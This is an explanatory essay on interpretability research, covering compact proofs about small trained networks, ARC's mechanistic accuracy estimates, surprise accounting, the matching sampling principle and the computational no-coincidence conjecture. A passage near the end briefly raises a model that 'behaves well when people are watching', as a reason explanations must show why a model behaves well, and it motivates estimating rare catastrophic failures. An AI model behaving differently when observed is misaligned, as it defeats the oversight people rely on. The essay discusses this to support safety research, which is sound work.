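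They then examined the networks on which their proof had failed. The account did not hold in 45 of the 100 networks. Some of these used different directions for different units, and these tended to have a higher loss and larger weights. Others lacked units for some of the pairs. Among the remaining 55 networks, the average guarantee was 91.7%. For a related group, A5, the account did not hold in 78% of the networks.

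This is the best evidence that the method can reveal what persuasive explanations miss. All 100 networks had the properties described in the two earlier papers, so someone who checked only those properties would have believed they understood every network. Wu and colleagues used the failed proofs to decide where to look for the exceptions.

Interventions had been less informative. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account by changing parts of a network and observing the effects. Wu and colleagues repeated these experiments on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the whole group and the identity, so the coset account can't apply. The effects still went in the same direction. For example, reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0 in both cases, and reversing both signs did no harm.

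Wu and colleagues conclude that compact proofs and interventions, such as causal scrubbing, complement each other. Interventions are better at refuting an account than at confirming it. Compact proofs are better at confirming one, because a tight bound from a short proof is strong evidence for an account, while a poor bound is only weak evidence against it. Wu and colleagues accept that the coset account contains real observations despite its score of 0%, and that their translation of it into a proof may have been too pessimistic.

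### What the standard rewards

Compact proofs give a precise reason why the earlier remark about counting ones explains XOR better than a table does. When there are many inputs, the remark leaves far fewer cases to check. On this view, that makes it the better explanation even if nobody finds it illuminating.

This makes human judgement unnecessary for deciding whether a bound is valid. Gross argues in his slides that this would matter most if AI systems produced the explanations, since people could trust the proofs without trusting the process that found them. The AXRP interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025) presents the approach as a way to benchmark interpretability by whether it helps prove things people care about. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend the approach for evaluating causal-mechanistic explanations from any source, because it rewards accuracy and simplicity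 directly.

People still have to decide what to prove. They can choose any score and any distribution of inputs that they can define mathematically. Defining them is easy for finding the largest of four numbers and very hard for giving honest advice. The choice of score also matters, because Wu and colleagues could not get meaningful bounds on the networks' loss, which also depends on how confident the answers are, even where they could bound the accuracy. A smaller problem is that Gross and colleagues' theorems concern exact real numbers, while computers round them. Gross and colleagues expect existing methods to close this gap.

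The measured savings leave out the computation needed to find the explanation. Wu and colleagues ran their automated search for ρ-sets several times on each network and kept the result with the highest bound. Choosing the best result doesn't make the bound less valid, but the 0.75 seconds covers only checking it. For networks this small, finding and checking the explanation takes far more computation than brute force.

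The most serious doubt is whether this approach scales. These networks have one layer, and when Yip and colleagues later studied modular addition with an added MLP layer, they could only prove limits far above the true error. Gross and colleagues reply that they offer a measure of understanding and don't claim to have solved scaling interpretability. They argue that if a compact proof is hard to find for a large network, that is because the network is hard to understand.

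That reply is convincing for the copying weights, where there was probably something left to understand, but less convincing for noise. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is no short reason why small errors cancel. If they are right, a researcher could know everything worth knowing about a network and still get a useless bound.

One way around this is to ask for guarantees over fewer inputs. Hadad and colleagues do this with certified circuits, but their guarantees don't cover the network's overall accuracy. Gross and colleagues suggest keeping the claim about overall accuracy but replacing worst-case assumptions about the unexplained parts with typical ones, which gives an estimate instead of a proof.

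## Finding the second-largest number: explanation as an accurate estimate

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, bases its notion of explanation on estimates that assume the typical case where a proof would assume the worst. According to ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026), explaining a trained network means deducing an estimate of its loss from its weights. The worked examples estimate accuracy, which is closely related to loss and easier to picture.

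ARC calls such an estimate mechanistic. It is derived from the network's weights and the input distribution, by working out what accuracy they should produce. The usual way to find a network's accuracy is to run it on a random sample of inputs and infer that it does about as well on the rest. Sampling works for any network because it uses nothing about how the network computes. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), a paper from ARC, illustrates the difference with two chess-playing networks. The obvious way to find out how often one beats the other is to let them play. To estimate this mechanistically, we would reason about the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of each network's strategy, without playing any games.

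ARC tried this on the compact proofs study's network for finding the largest of several numbers. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) reports that the estimate roughly followed the cubic proof but approximated the leftover errors instead of bounding them, and that it came much closer to the true accuracy than any of the guarantees did. But an estimate of this kind is open to revision. It treats parts of the network as unrelated until someone points out a connection, so a connection that nobody noticed can make it wrong.

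### Two ways to score an estimate

A mechanistic estimate can still be poor. For example, if a network has to choose among ten positions, someone could deduce an accuracy of 10% without looking at its weights. ARC therefore scores estimates in two ways.

One score compares squared error with computing cost. If a network's true accuracy is p, an estimate from N random inputs has an expected squared error of

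p(1 − p) / N

For a network with 95.3% accuracy, 1,000 samples typically estimate that accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points, and 100,000 samples to within about 0.07. A mechanistic estimate does well if it gets at least as close with the same amount of arithmetic. ARC conjectures that this is always possible given suitable advice about the network. Since one estimate could be right by luck, ARC adds enough noise to the weights to change the network's accuracy significantly, and averages the estimate's squared error over many noisy copies.

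The other score, surprise accounting, is in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a coin that lands heads carries one bit and ten heads in a row carry ten. The score has two parts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first part counts every check in the explanation that comes out right for no reason given so far. The second measures how unlikely the network's behaviour still is once we have the explanation.

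ARC demonstrates the method on a logic circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed into two halves, each a tree of seven "and" and "or" gates with scattered negations, and a final gate joins the halves. The gates and negations look random, but the circuit outputs "true" for all 256 possible combinations of inputs. The table shows the score for four successive explanations.

| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
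|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is "or" | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the negations in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every "and" in one half matches an "or" in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is as surprising as a coin toss. Specifying that the final gate is an "or" rather than an "and" takes one bit. An "or" of two random values is true three quarters of the time, so the surprise of each output falls to about 0.4 bits. Specifying the pattern of negations takes another 15 bits and removes barely that much surprise in total, since it raises the chance of "true" only from 75% to 78%. But together with the pattern of gates, it shows that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, just as (not a or not b) is the negation of (a and b). A statement joined by "or" to its own negation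 is always true, so the outputs are no longer surprising at all.

The last explanation happens to be a proof. The second is not, because an "or" can be false, but it still explains something, and the score measures how much.

### When the accounts balance

A cleverer explanation of this circuit would almost certainly not get below 23 bits. The builder picked one half at random, copied and negated it to make the other, and joined them with "or". These steps fixed 23 yes-or-no choices that could have gone the other way, and the explanation accounts for each of them once.

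Training selects a network's weights. If about one in 2ᵏ random settings would perform as well as the trained one, training supplied roughly k bits of optimisation. Suppose an explanation of the network relies on 1,000 bits of coincidence but training supplied only 40. Most of the coincidences can't be independent, so some must follow from others or from a regularity that the explanation has missed. If the explanation contains no more than k bits of surprise, there is no reason to expect a better one, and ARC calls this full understanding.

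The definition does not require an explanation to be short or clear. When a network has memorised a list of unrelated facts, the best explanation of its answers may be the list itself. ARC accepts a lookup table as good enough whenever no other explanation has a lower total. Someone who expects an explanation to be illuminating, however, would probably conclude that there was nothing to explain.

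### Ten weights and two numbers

AlgZoo is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, each trained on a simple task. ARC has spent the most time on those that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent networks, which read a sequence one number at a time and update the same set of neurons with the same weights at every step. If h is the list of the neurons' values, which starts at zero, and x is the next number, the update is

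h ← ReLU(W·h + u·x)

After the last number, another set of weights V turns h into one score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. The input numbers come from a standard normal distribution.

The network for two numbers has two neurons and ten weights (two in u, four in W and four in V). The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. The network picks the wrong position about once in 13,000 tries, and the task is to deduce that error rate.

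It helps to start with a perfect version that ARC built by hand. After the first number x₀, its neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀), whose difference is x₀. After the second number x₁, they hold

ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁)

Only one of these two neurons can be positive at a time. The first raises the score of position 0, and the second raises the score of position 1. For the inputs 3 and 5, the neurons' values are 2 and 0, so the network picks position 0, which contains the 3.

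The trained network is a slightly crooked version of this. We can rescale its neurons without changing its outputs, so that both weights in u become 1 or −1. If x₀ is positive, the neurons then end up holding

ReLU(x₁ − p·x₀) and ReLU(r·x₀ − x₁)

where p is at most 1 and r is at least 1. Let Δ be the score for position 1 minus the score for position 0. It equals −A times the first neuron plus B times the second, where A and B are positive. The network is right if Δ is negative whenever x₁ is the larger number and positive whenever x₀ is. Each neuron is either active or zero, which leaves three cases.

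| Where x₁ lies | Active neurons | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Above r·x₀ | First | A·(p·x₀ − x₁) |
| Between p·x₀ and r·x₀ | Both | (A·p + B·r)·x₀ − (A + B)·x₁ |
| Below p·x₀ | Second | B·(r·x₀ − x₁) |

In the first case, x₁ is larger than x₀ and p is at most 1, so Δ is negative, as it should be. In the last case, x₁ is smaller and r is at least 1, so Δ is correctly positive. The middle case contains the line where the two numbers are equal. There the sign is right everywhere only if the two coefficients match, which requires A·(1 − p) = B·(r − 1), so the amount by which p falls short of 1 has to offset the amount by which r exceeds it. In the trained network, the coefficients match to within about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹). Negative values of x₀ give three more cases that work the same way with two other weights, and the coefficients in their middle case match about as closely.

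So the network errs only on pairs that fall in a thin sliver between the line x₀ = x₁ and its own dividing line. A pair of independent normal numbers is equally likely to lie in any direction from zero, so the chance of landing in a sliver is its angle as a share of the full circle. The two slivers, one for each middle case, have a combined angle of about 1/2,048 of a radian. A full circle is 2π radians, so the error rate is about

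1 / (2π · 2¹¹) ≈ 1 / 13,000

This is very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network. The deduction takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

ARC's tally of surprise comes to about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four weights in W is larger or smaller than 1 in size.
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer cases.
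- 22 bits for the near-match in the two middle cases, at 11 bits each.

Rescaling the neurons and dividing the inputs into cases add no surprise, because those steps don't depend on how the weights turned out. The calculation is almost exact, so hardly any surprise remains.

The second item looks like double counting. In each outer case only one neuron is active, and the ratio of the two coefficients is just the weight p or r (or its counterpart for negative x₀), whose size the first item already covers. A stricter count would give 36 bits. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion much, because nobody measured how much optimisation went into the network. ARC judges that 40 bits plausibly matches that amount, since training probably had to make the middle coefficients nearly equal, and on that basis is "relatively comfortable" in claiming full understanding.

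ARC admits that the method is close to brute force, since it goes through the cases one at a time. By this standard, that isn't a defect with six cases, but it becomes one as the sequences get longer, because the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

### Thirty-two weights and three numbers

The next network ARC analysed has four neurons, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. Going through every case would already add too much surprise, so ARC used approximate symmetries, which let one check cover several cases. The handmade network for two numbers has an exact symmetry. Reversing the signs of both inputs only swaps the values of its two neurons, so whatever we work out for positive x₀ carries over to negative x₀. In a trained network such symmetries hold only approximately, so each one that an estimate relies on saves work but introduces some error.

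ARC made two estimates of this network's accuracy, using different symmetries and different amounts of computation. The estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands the network, but is less sure of this than in the smaller case. The analysis also showed how to improve the network, and a version with weights set by hand is 99.99% accurate.

### 432 weights and ten numbers

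The third network has 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input and finds the second-largest 95.3% of the time. Although the network is tiny, analysing it case by case is infeasible. Its 432 weights, at 32 bits each, hold 13,824 bits, and training can't have supplied more bits of optimisation than that. If checking each case took even one bit, an explanation with more than 13,824 cases would exceed this limit.

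ARC looked instead for neurons whose values have a simple meaning, much as other researchers in mechanistic interpretability do. Two of them, neurons 2 and 4, receive almost nothing from the other 14. With the weights rounded to whole numbers, their updates are

neuron 2 ← ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)

neuron 4 ← ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

Together they keep track of the largest number so far. To see why, suppose their sum is the running maximum m (counted as 0 if no number has been positive). At the next step, neuron 2 takes the value m. The new value of neuron 4 follows from an identity that holds for any two numbers:

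ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b

With a = x and b = m, neuron 4 becomes max(x, m) − m, the amount by which the new number raises the maximum. The new sum is then max(x, m), which is the new running maximum. Both neurons start at zero, so by induction this holds at every step. For the sequence 1, 4, 2, 3 they take these values:

| Number read | Neuron 2 (previous maximum) | Neuron 4 (increase) | Sum (maximum so far) |
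|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Three more neurons build on this pair. Neuron 7 subtracts the newest number from the running maximum. Neuron 6 subtracts the newest number from the value of neuron 2, which lags one step behind. By the same identity, neuron 6 holds the maximum of all the numbers except the second most recent, minus the newest. Neuron 1 combines the other four and holds the maximum of all the numbers except the third most recent, minus the newest.

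ARC calls these leave-one-out maxima. Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. In the example, the third most recent number is 4. After the last step, neuron 7 holds 4 − 3 = 1 and neuron 1 holds 3 − 3 = 0. Because these values differ, the 4 must have been the largest number, and adding the newest number, 3, back to neuron 1's value gives the second-largest.

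ARC extended the idea into a handmade network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and uses them to answer correctly 99% of the time. This shows that a network can solve the task this way, but the handmade network needs 22 neurons and the trained one has only 16.

Most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have many strong connections, so they don't separate into neat groups like the first five. ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the handmade network. The derivation also rounds the weights. The rounding error grows as neurons build on other neurons, and ARC did not work out how large it becomes. These gaps would matter less if the explanation still led to a good estimate of the network's accuracy, but it doesn't, so ARC considers it incomplete.

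### The challenge and the replies

ARC ended the post with a challenge to find a method that estimates this network's accuracy mechanistically and matches the squared error of random sampling while using the same amount of computation. Running the network on one sequence takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications, so a method allowed 3 million has to come within about 0.7 percentage points of the true accuracy, on average over noisy copies of the network. ARC would consider such a method a major breakthrough, though it generally expects full understanding to be harder still.

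Two readers took up the network in the comments on *AlgZoo*. The first studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that a simple formula describes what each of them receives from the previous step:

a(δ)·M + b(δ)·max(S, 0)

Here M is the largest number so far, S is the second-largest, and δ is the number of steps since the largest arrived. The coefficients a and b differ between neurons and change regularly with δ. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variance. The reader acknowledged that they only partly understood how the weights produce this behaviour and did not know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

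The second reader, Martin Keane, found that setting all but the two largest numbers to zero raises the network's accuracy to 100%. Disabling almost any neuron greatly reduces accuracy, so the network has few idle parts. In Keane's account, the neurons' values together trace a spiral from step to step, and the output weights convert the angle along the spiral into a position. A smaller adjustment, about a quarter of the size, distinguishes sequences where the largest number comes first from those where the second-largest does.

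Jacob Hilton of ARC replied that Keane seemed to be getting close and asked whether the argument could become an estimate of the accuracy. That would require deducing the correlations in Keane's account from the weights instead of observing them in runs of the network. This objection to observed correlations also applies to much of the evidence in earlier sections, such as the share of variance that a formula accounts for. A measured correlation is a finding from a sample. It may be reliable, but it is another fact about the network that needs explaining, and it would be counted as surprise in surprise accounting.

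Keane then tried a more deductive approach. Once a large number has arrived, the set of active neurons follows a fairly stable pattern over the remaining steps. If we take that pattern as given, we know which ReLUs pass their input on and which return zero, so each step is linear and all the remaining steps combine into a single matrix. Two or three directions in this matrix account for most of the variation in the scores.

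Keane was unsure whether this met the brief, and there is reason to think it doesn't yet, because the calculation takes only the two largest numbers as input. The network's errors, which occur on 4.7% of sequences, depend on the other eight. When those eight are zero, the network is always right, so an account of only those sequences would predict 100% accuracy.

In a later comment, Hilton described the readers' progress as "fairly marginal" and recalled no other specific work on these networks in the preceding six months. No solution appears to have been published by October 2026. ARC has had more success with networks whose weights are random. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that beat sampling, but those methods don't carry over to trained weights. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* announces prizes for better methods, also only for random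 networks.

### Numbers without stories and stories without numbers

ARC hopes eventually to use an algorithm to produce mechanistic estimates for networks far too large for anyone to read. The result might be a long calculation that gives an accurate number but no account a person could follow. ARC describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability". *Low probability estimation*, a talk summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, however, suggests that beating sampling by exploiting structure could be a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

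An accurate number isn't an explanation by itself, because it is sometimes too easy to get. Guessing that the two-number network is always right takes no work and is off by only 1 part in 13,000. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* makes the same point about a combination lock that almost never opens. Guessing that a random combination has no chance of opening it gives a tiny squared error but takes no insight into the lock. Averaging over noisy copies of a network addresses the problem of constant guesses, because they stay the same when the accuracy changes from copy to copy.

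It doesn't deal with a subtler case that Hilton raises in explaining why a contest on trained networks would be hard to design. Contestants could train many similar networks, measure how each behaves, and fit a statistical model that predicts the behaviour from the weights. The predictions would take little computation and might be very accurate, and Hilton expects that they would be hard to beat with mechanistic methods. But such a model only captures correlations between weights and behaviour. Measuring squared error and computing time isn't enough to distinguish its predictions from a deduction, so someone has to check how the estimate was produced.

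The deduction, then, explains the accuracy, and the estimate is a test of the deduction. Whether a deduction that nobody can follow counts as an explanation depends on the choice Erasmus and colleagues described between explaining something and making a person understand it. Such a deduction would at least have an advantage over a complete trace of the network's arithmetic, because to compete with sampling on computing time it must treat many inputs together, and so it has to use something they have in common.

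The leave-one-out maxima are the opposite case, a readable explanation that gives no estimate of accuracy. They describe what five neurons compute, to a good approximation, and a short argument by induction shows why. This explains something about the network, but nobody could use it to work out that the network is right 95.3% of the time rather than 80% or 99%. The clock account of modular addition also left a remainder unexplained, but that remainder hardly affected the answers, whereas here it determines about one answer in twenty.

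For the two-number network, we have both a story and a numerical estimate. Two neurons each compare the numbers, one slightly too low and the other slightly too high, and their errors nearly cancel. The estimate follows from how nearly they cancel, and anyone can check it by running the network. ARC is more interested in estimating the probability of rare events, including failures so rare that a sample of any practical size would probably contain none. For those failures, we would have no measured value to compare with the estimate, so we would have to judge it by how accurate the method had been on failures common enough to count.

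## Random formulas, circuits and networks: whether every regularity has an explanation

ARC does not yet have an adequate explanation of the 432-weight network that finds the second-largest number. Either a better explanation exists and nobody has found it, or part of the network's accuracy has no explanation. ARC bases its research on the first possibility, assuming that whenever a formula, circuit or network does something that would be very unlikely by chance, its structure contains a reason that can be described reasonably briefly. Random objects are a good place to start testing this assumption because they are easy to define and nobody trained them to do anything.

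### Independent until shown otherwise

Mathematicians often estimate quantities they can't calculate. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe a rule behind many of these estimates. If we know how likely two events are but know of no connection between them, we multiply their probabilities to estimate the chance of both. The rest of the argument can be ordinary deduction, and we revise the estimate if someone points out a connection.

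In a 3-SAT formula, for example, a clause with three different variables is false for one of the eight combinations of their values, so a random assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8. The presumption of independence estimates the probability of satisfying two such clauses as (7/8)² = 49/64. This is exact if the clauses have no variables in common, but if they share any, the true probability is different.

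| Clauses | Estimate | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| (a or b or c), (d or e or f) | 49/64 | 49/64 |
| (a or b or c), (a or d or e) | 49/64 | 50/64 |
| (a or b or c), (not a or d or e) | 49/64 | 48/64 |

In the second row, making *a* true satisfies both clauses, and making it false leaves each with a 3/4 chance of being satisfied, so the probability is ½ + ½·(3/4)² = 50/64. In the third row, either value of *a* satisfies one clause and leaves the other with a 3/4 chance, so the probability is 48/64.

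Someone who knew that the clauses shared a variable, but not whether the signs matched, should still answer 49/64, which is midway between the two. More generally, if a generator chooses every literal at random, the average over all formulas with m clauses is exactly (7/8)ᵐ. The presumption gives the right answer for the average formula, and the shared variables show how a particular formula differs from that average.

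The corrections can be much larger than 1/64. Christiano and colleagues describe a three-input circuit where treating every gate's inputs as independent gives a 47% chance that the output is 1. The true chance is 25%, and the estimate is too high because two of the gates share an input.

The presumption can also give the right average number of solutions but the wrong density at which solutions disappear. A random formula with n variables and m clauses has 2ⁿ·(7/8)ᵐ solutions on average, which is more than 1 up to about 5.19 clauses per variable. If different assignments succeeded or failed independently, large random formulas would usually have solutions up to that density, but the solutions disappear at 4.267. Assignments that differ in only a few variables satisfy mostly the same clauses, so solutions tend to come in large groups. Between the two densities, a few formulas with enormous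 numbers of solutions keep the average high, while most formulas have none. Physicists calculated the 4.267 figure by accounting for such dependencies, and Christiano and colleagues list work of this kind among their examples of heuristic arguments.

### A certainty that fell to zero

An estimate of this sort can assign complete certainty to a false conclusion. Christiano and colleagues use this method to guess whether aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers, without using the proof of Fermat's last theorem. They count how many numbers in a given range are sums of two nth powers and how many are nth powers, and presume that the two properties are unrelated.

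For n = 4, this gives a 2.8% chance that any solution exists. Checking one small case lowers it to 2.3%. Any multiple of a solution is also a solution, and allowing for this lowers it to 1.4%. Correcting for where the numbers lie in the range and for their remainders after division by 5 raises it to 2.2%.

For n = 3, the same reasoning makes a solution practically certain, with about three expected among numbers up to a million, but there are none. This had a 5% chance of happening by luck, but there is a reason for it. An algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and further analysis shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimated probability of a solution falls from 1 to 0.

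Christiano and colleagues suspect that every such surprise has a reason someone could find. In 1853, Chebyshev noticed that primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than they leave remainder 1. Mathematicians took many decades to find a heuristic argument for this. Christiano and colleagues think most well-studied regularities in mathematics now have a heuristic argument, even where nobody has a proof. From a sample of Wikipedia's unsolved problems in number theory, they estimate that they could find a convincing one for more than 75%. They warn against taking this figure too seriously, because without a formal definition of a good argument they can't rule out their own bias.

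No such definition exists yet. They list six properties a formal version should have, including that its estimates add up correctly and that irrelevant or repeated arguments don't change them. They know of no method with all six. Their own best attempt tracks only the correlations named in an argument, and it can give a negative estimate for the average of a square, which can never be negative.

### The matching sampling principle

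In 2025, ARC adopted a goal that it can test without first settling what a valid heuristic argument is. The matching sampling principle, which ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets out, concerns the average output of a network over random inputs. For every network layout, it claims, there is an estimation procedure, and for every setting of the weights there is a piece of advice describing the network's structure. Together they meet four conditions for any number of samples N:

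- The advice is no longer than some fixed multiple of the length of the weights.
- The procedure takes no longer than some fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network on N inputs.
- The squared error is at most V/N, where V is the variance of the network's output. This is the expected squared error of an average over N random inputs.
- The procedure is mechanistic.

As stated, the principle has a loophole. The average output is a single number, so the advice could be that number, and the procedure could produce a perfect estimate by copying it, without explaining anything.

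To close the loophole, ARC splits the network's input into a context c and a remainder x. The advice has to be fixed before anyone draws c at random, and the procedure must then estimate the average over x for that particular c. The condition on the error becomes

average over c of (estimate − true average)² ≤ (average over c of V(c)) / N

For satisfiability, c could be a formula and x an assignment, and the output would be 1 if x satisfies c. A context of 100 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, too many for the advice to list an answer for each. The condition covers only the average over c because some contexts might encode complicated programs, and advice written in advance could not describe the structure of all of them.

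ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it gives an example. Suppose the only available argument about a network with 2ⁿ inputs suggests that its average output is 0, but a procedure tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average near 1. A mechanistic procedure has to answer 100/2ⁿ, because it has found 100 ones and has no argument that there are more. ARC's rule of thumb, which it admits is not entirely correct, is that a method is mechanistic if it avoids random and pseudorandom sampling. Without the requirement that the procedure be mechanistic, sampling would satisfy the other conditions and the principle would be trivial.

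To explain why it believes the principle, ARC starts with a circuit that has 100 inputs, each 0 or 1. A simple argument gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference, which is too large to be chance, so something in the circuit must cause it. Several gates might share inputs, and the advice can include this. Or only the first ten inputs might matter, and the circuit might happen to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The advice then only has to identify the ten inputs, because the procedure can check the combinations itself. If the procedure has time to check only 512 of them, it can assume that half of the rest output 1. Its expected squared error is then about a quarter of that from 512 random samples.

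This reasoning also makes the principle hard to refute. If a procedure does worse than sampling, ARC concludes that the advice must have left out some of the structure. Any failure can therefore mean that nobody has found the right advice yet, so solved problems are the most useful evidence.

### What ARC has solved

ARC reported in 2025 that it had a method for intersections of random half-spaces. Given k random directions in a space of many dimensions, the task is to estimate the chance that another random direction makes an angle of at most 90° with all of them. The presumption of independence gives 1/2ᵏ. For two directions 80° apart, that is 25%, but the exact answer is (180 − 80)/360, or 27.8%. For many directions, ARC's method adds one direction at a time, keeps the best approximation by a polynomial of limited degree at each step, and then calculates the average of the final polynomial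 exactly. More computing time allows a higher degree.

A generalisation of this method estimates the fraction of all assignments that satisfy a random formula. This is consistent with satisfiability being hard to decide. For 20 variables and 91 three-literal clauses, the average fraction is about 5 in a million, so an estimate only as precise as one from 1,000 random samples couldn't distinguish a formula with a few solutions from one with none.

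As of October 2026, ARC does not seem to have published the details of either method, but it has published its result on random networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. These networks have n inputs, a fixed number of hidden layers with n units each, and random weights. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network when its inputs follow a normal distribution.

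In the first layer, the weighted sum that enters each unit is also normal, with a standard deviation σ set by the weights. The ReLU's output averages about 0.4σ. But the units' outputs are not normal, and they depend on one another because the units share inputs. The method therefore passes statistics called cumulants from layer to layer. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution. Ignoring most cumulants above a chosen order extends the presumption of independence to groups of more than two quantities.

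The researchers prove that in sufficiently wide networks, one version of the method reaches a given accuracy about n times faster than sampling. In their 2025 announcement, they had claimed only that it competed with sampling. The proof requires a fairly small target error and polynomial activation functions instead of ReLUs. For larger target errors, they prove only that the method matches sampling. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of over 100. Its advantage was greatest for rare outputs. The researchers expect the method's error to grow with the number of layers.

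The advice is empty in all these problems because random weights have no learned structure to describe. The results show that deduction can match sampling where there is little structure, but they are not evidence that the structure that training creates always has a short description.

ARC's first attempt at a trained network uses two layers, with random weights in a very wide hidden layer and trained weights in the second layer. The cumulants that the method ignores may be the largest in this network, so ARC supplies tables of coefficients as advice. In 2025 ARC still had no efficient way to sum the resulting series unless the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input.

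### Coincidences in circuits

ARC has also stated its belief about explanations as a problem in complexity theory, the computational no-coincidence conjecture, which Eric Neyman set out in 2025. It concerns reversible circuits that take 3n bits and return 3n bits. Every step in a reversible circuit can be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs. The relevant property is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

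This would be extremely unlikely in a random circuit. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 1/2ⁿ of giving an output that does too, so we expect about 2ⁿ exceptions. For n = 10, that is 1,024 exceptions, and under the presumption of independence the chance of having none is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that only flips the last bit turns every final 0 into a 1.

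According to the conjecture, there is always some such reason, and a computer can check it quickly. More exactly, there is a polynomial-time verifier that receives a circuit and a string of advice, and it meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with the property, some advice of polynomial length makes the verifier accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

Unlike a proof checker, which must never accept a false claim, this verifier may accept some circuits that lack the property, as long as the ones it accepts are rare among random circuits. The advice only has to identify a feature of the circuit that nearly all random circuits lack.

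The weaker 99% condition avoids implying that NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. A designer can build a reversible circuit that uses the n zeros in its input as working space to evaluate a formula, and whose output ends in n zeros exactly when the input makes the formula true. The circuit then has the property exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. A verifier that never made a mistake would therefore provide short, quickly checkable refutations of all unsatisfiable formulas, so NP would equal coNP.

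If NP equaled coNP, an error-free verifier would exist, and the conjecture would follow because almost all random circuits lack the property. Disproving the conjecture would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP. The conjecture is precise, but nobody is likely to refute it outright soon.

### Explanations that nobody is meant to read

Neither the conjecture nor the matching sampling principle requires that a person understand the advice. ARC expects an explanation of a network to be written in a formal language, and perhaps to be as long and as incomprehensible as the network itself. A program would read it and produce the estimate. Unlike Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who propose a Principle of Explanatory Optimism, ARC believes that much of the structure will be too complex for people to understand fully.

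ARC accepts this because it wants to use the explanations for tasks such as estimating the probability of a rare catastrophe. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 1 in 10¹⁸, so estimating it directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. If we know how the conditions combine, we can estimate their probabilities separately, using about 3 million samples in total, and multiply the results. A program can do the multiplication even if no one understands the conditions.

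A long explanation is useful only if someone can find it. ARC therefore has a second version of the principle, under which another program can always build the explanation while the network trains, in at most a fixed multiple of the training time. If that program took as long as training, the total computation would double, which ARC considers acceptable to avoid a catastrophe. This version is stronger than the claim that an explanation exists, and ARC has not shown that it holds for any network trained on real data.

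### Facts without reasons

Real data raise a difficulty that random circuits do not. A language model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" because of Australian history, which is not in its weights. Within the model, the capital is just a fact learned in training. An explanation must be allowed to list such facts without explaining them, or it could never end. But it also needs a rule for which facts it may list. If an explanation could simply list "the model behaves well when people are watching" as a fact, it would leave out what people most need to know, which is why the model behaves well.

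One possible reply draws on ARC's idea of building the explanation during training. The explanation could take as given whatever the network learned directly from the data, and derive whatever the network computes from other things it has learned. That might separate the two cases, since good behaviour presumably depends on many other parts of the network, while the name of a capital may not. But nobody has demonstrated such a separation. The question doesn't arise in the problems ARC has solved, because their inputs come from distributions with a known mathematical form. ARC suggests replacing real inputs with the outputs of a second network that imitates them, but that network would also have learned facts from data.

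Simon DeDeo raises a more general doubt in *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024). Results in complexity theory suggest that many true mathematical statements have only exponentially long proofs, and a proof that long can't serve as a good reason. Either mathematicians somehow come across mainly the truths that have good reasons, or good reasons need not correspond to good proofs.

Christiano and colleagues would accept the second possibility. They imagine a complicated function that assigns 0 or 1 to every whole number without any pattern. About half the values should be 1, so it is almost certainly true that, for every N above 100, more than 1% of the first N values are 1. But a proof would need some pattern to work with, and there is none. They think this lack of pattern makes the claim easy to explain as well as unprovable.

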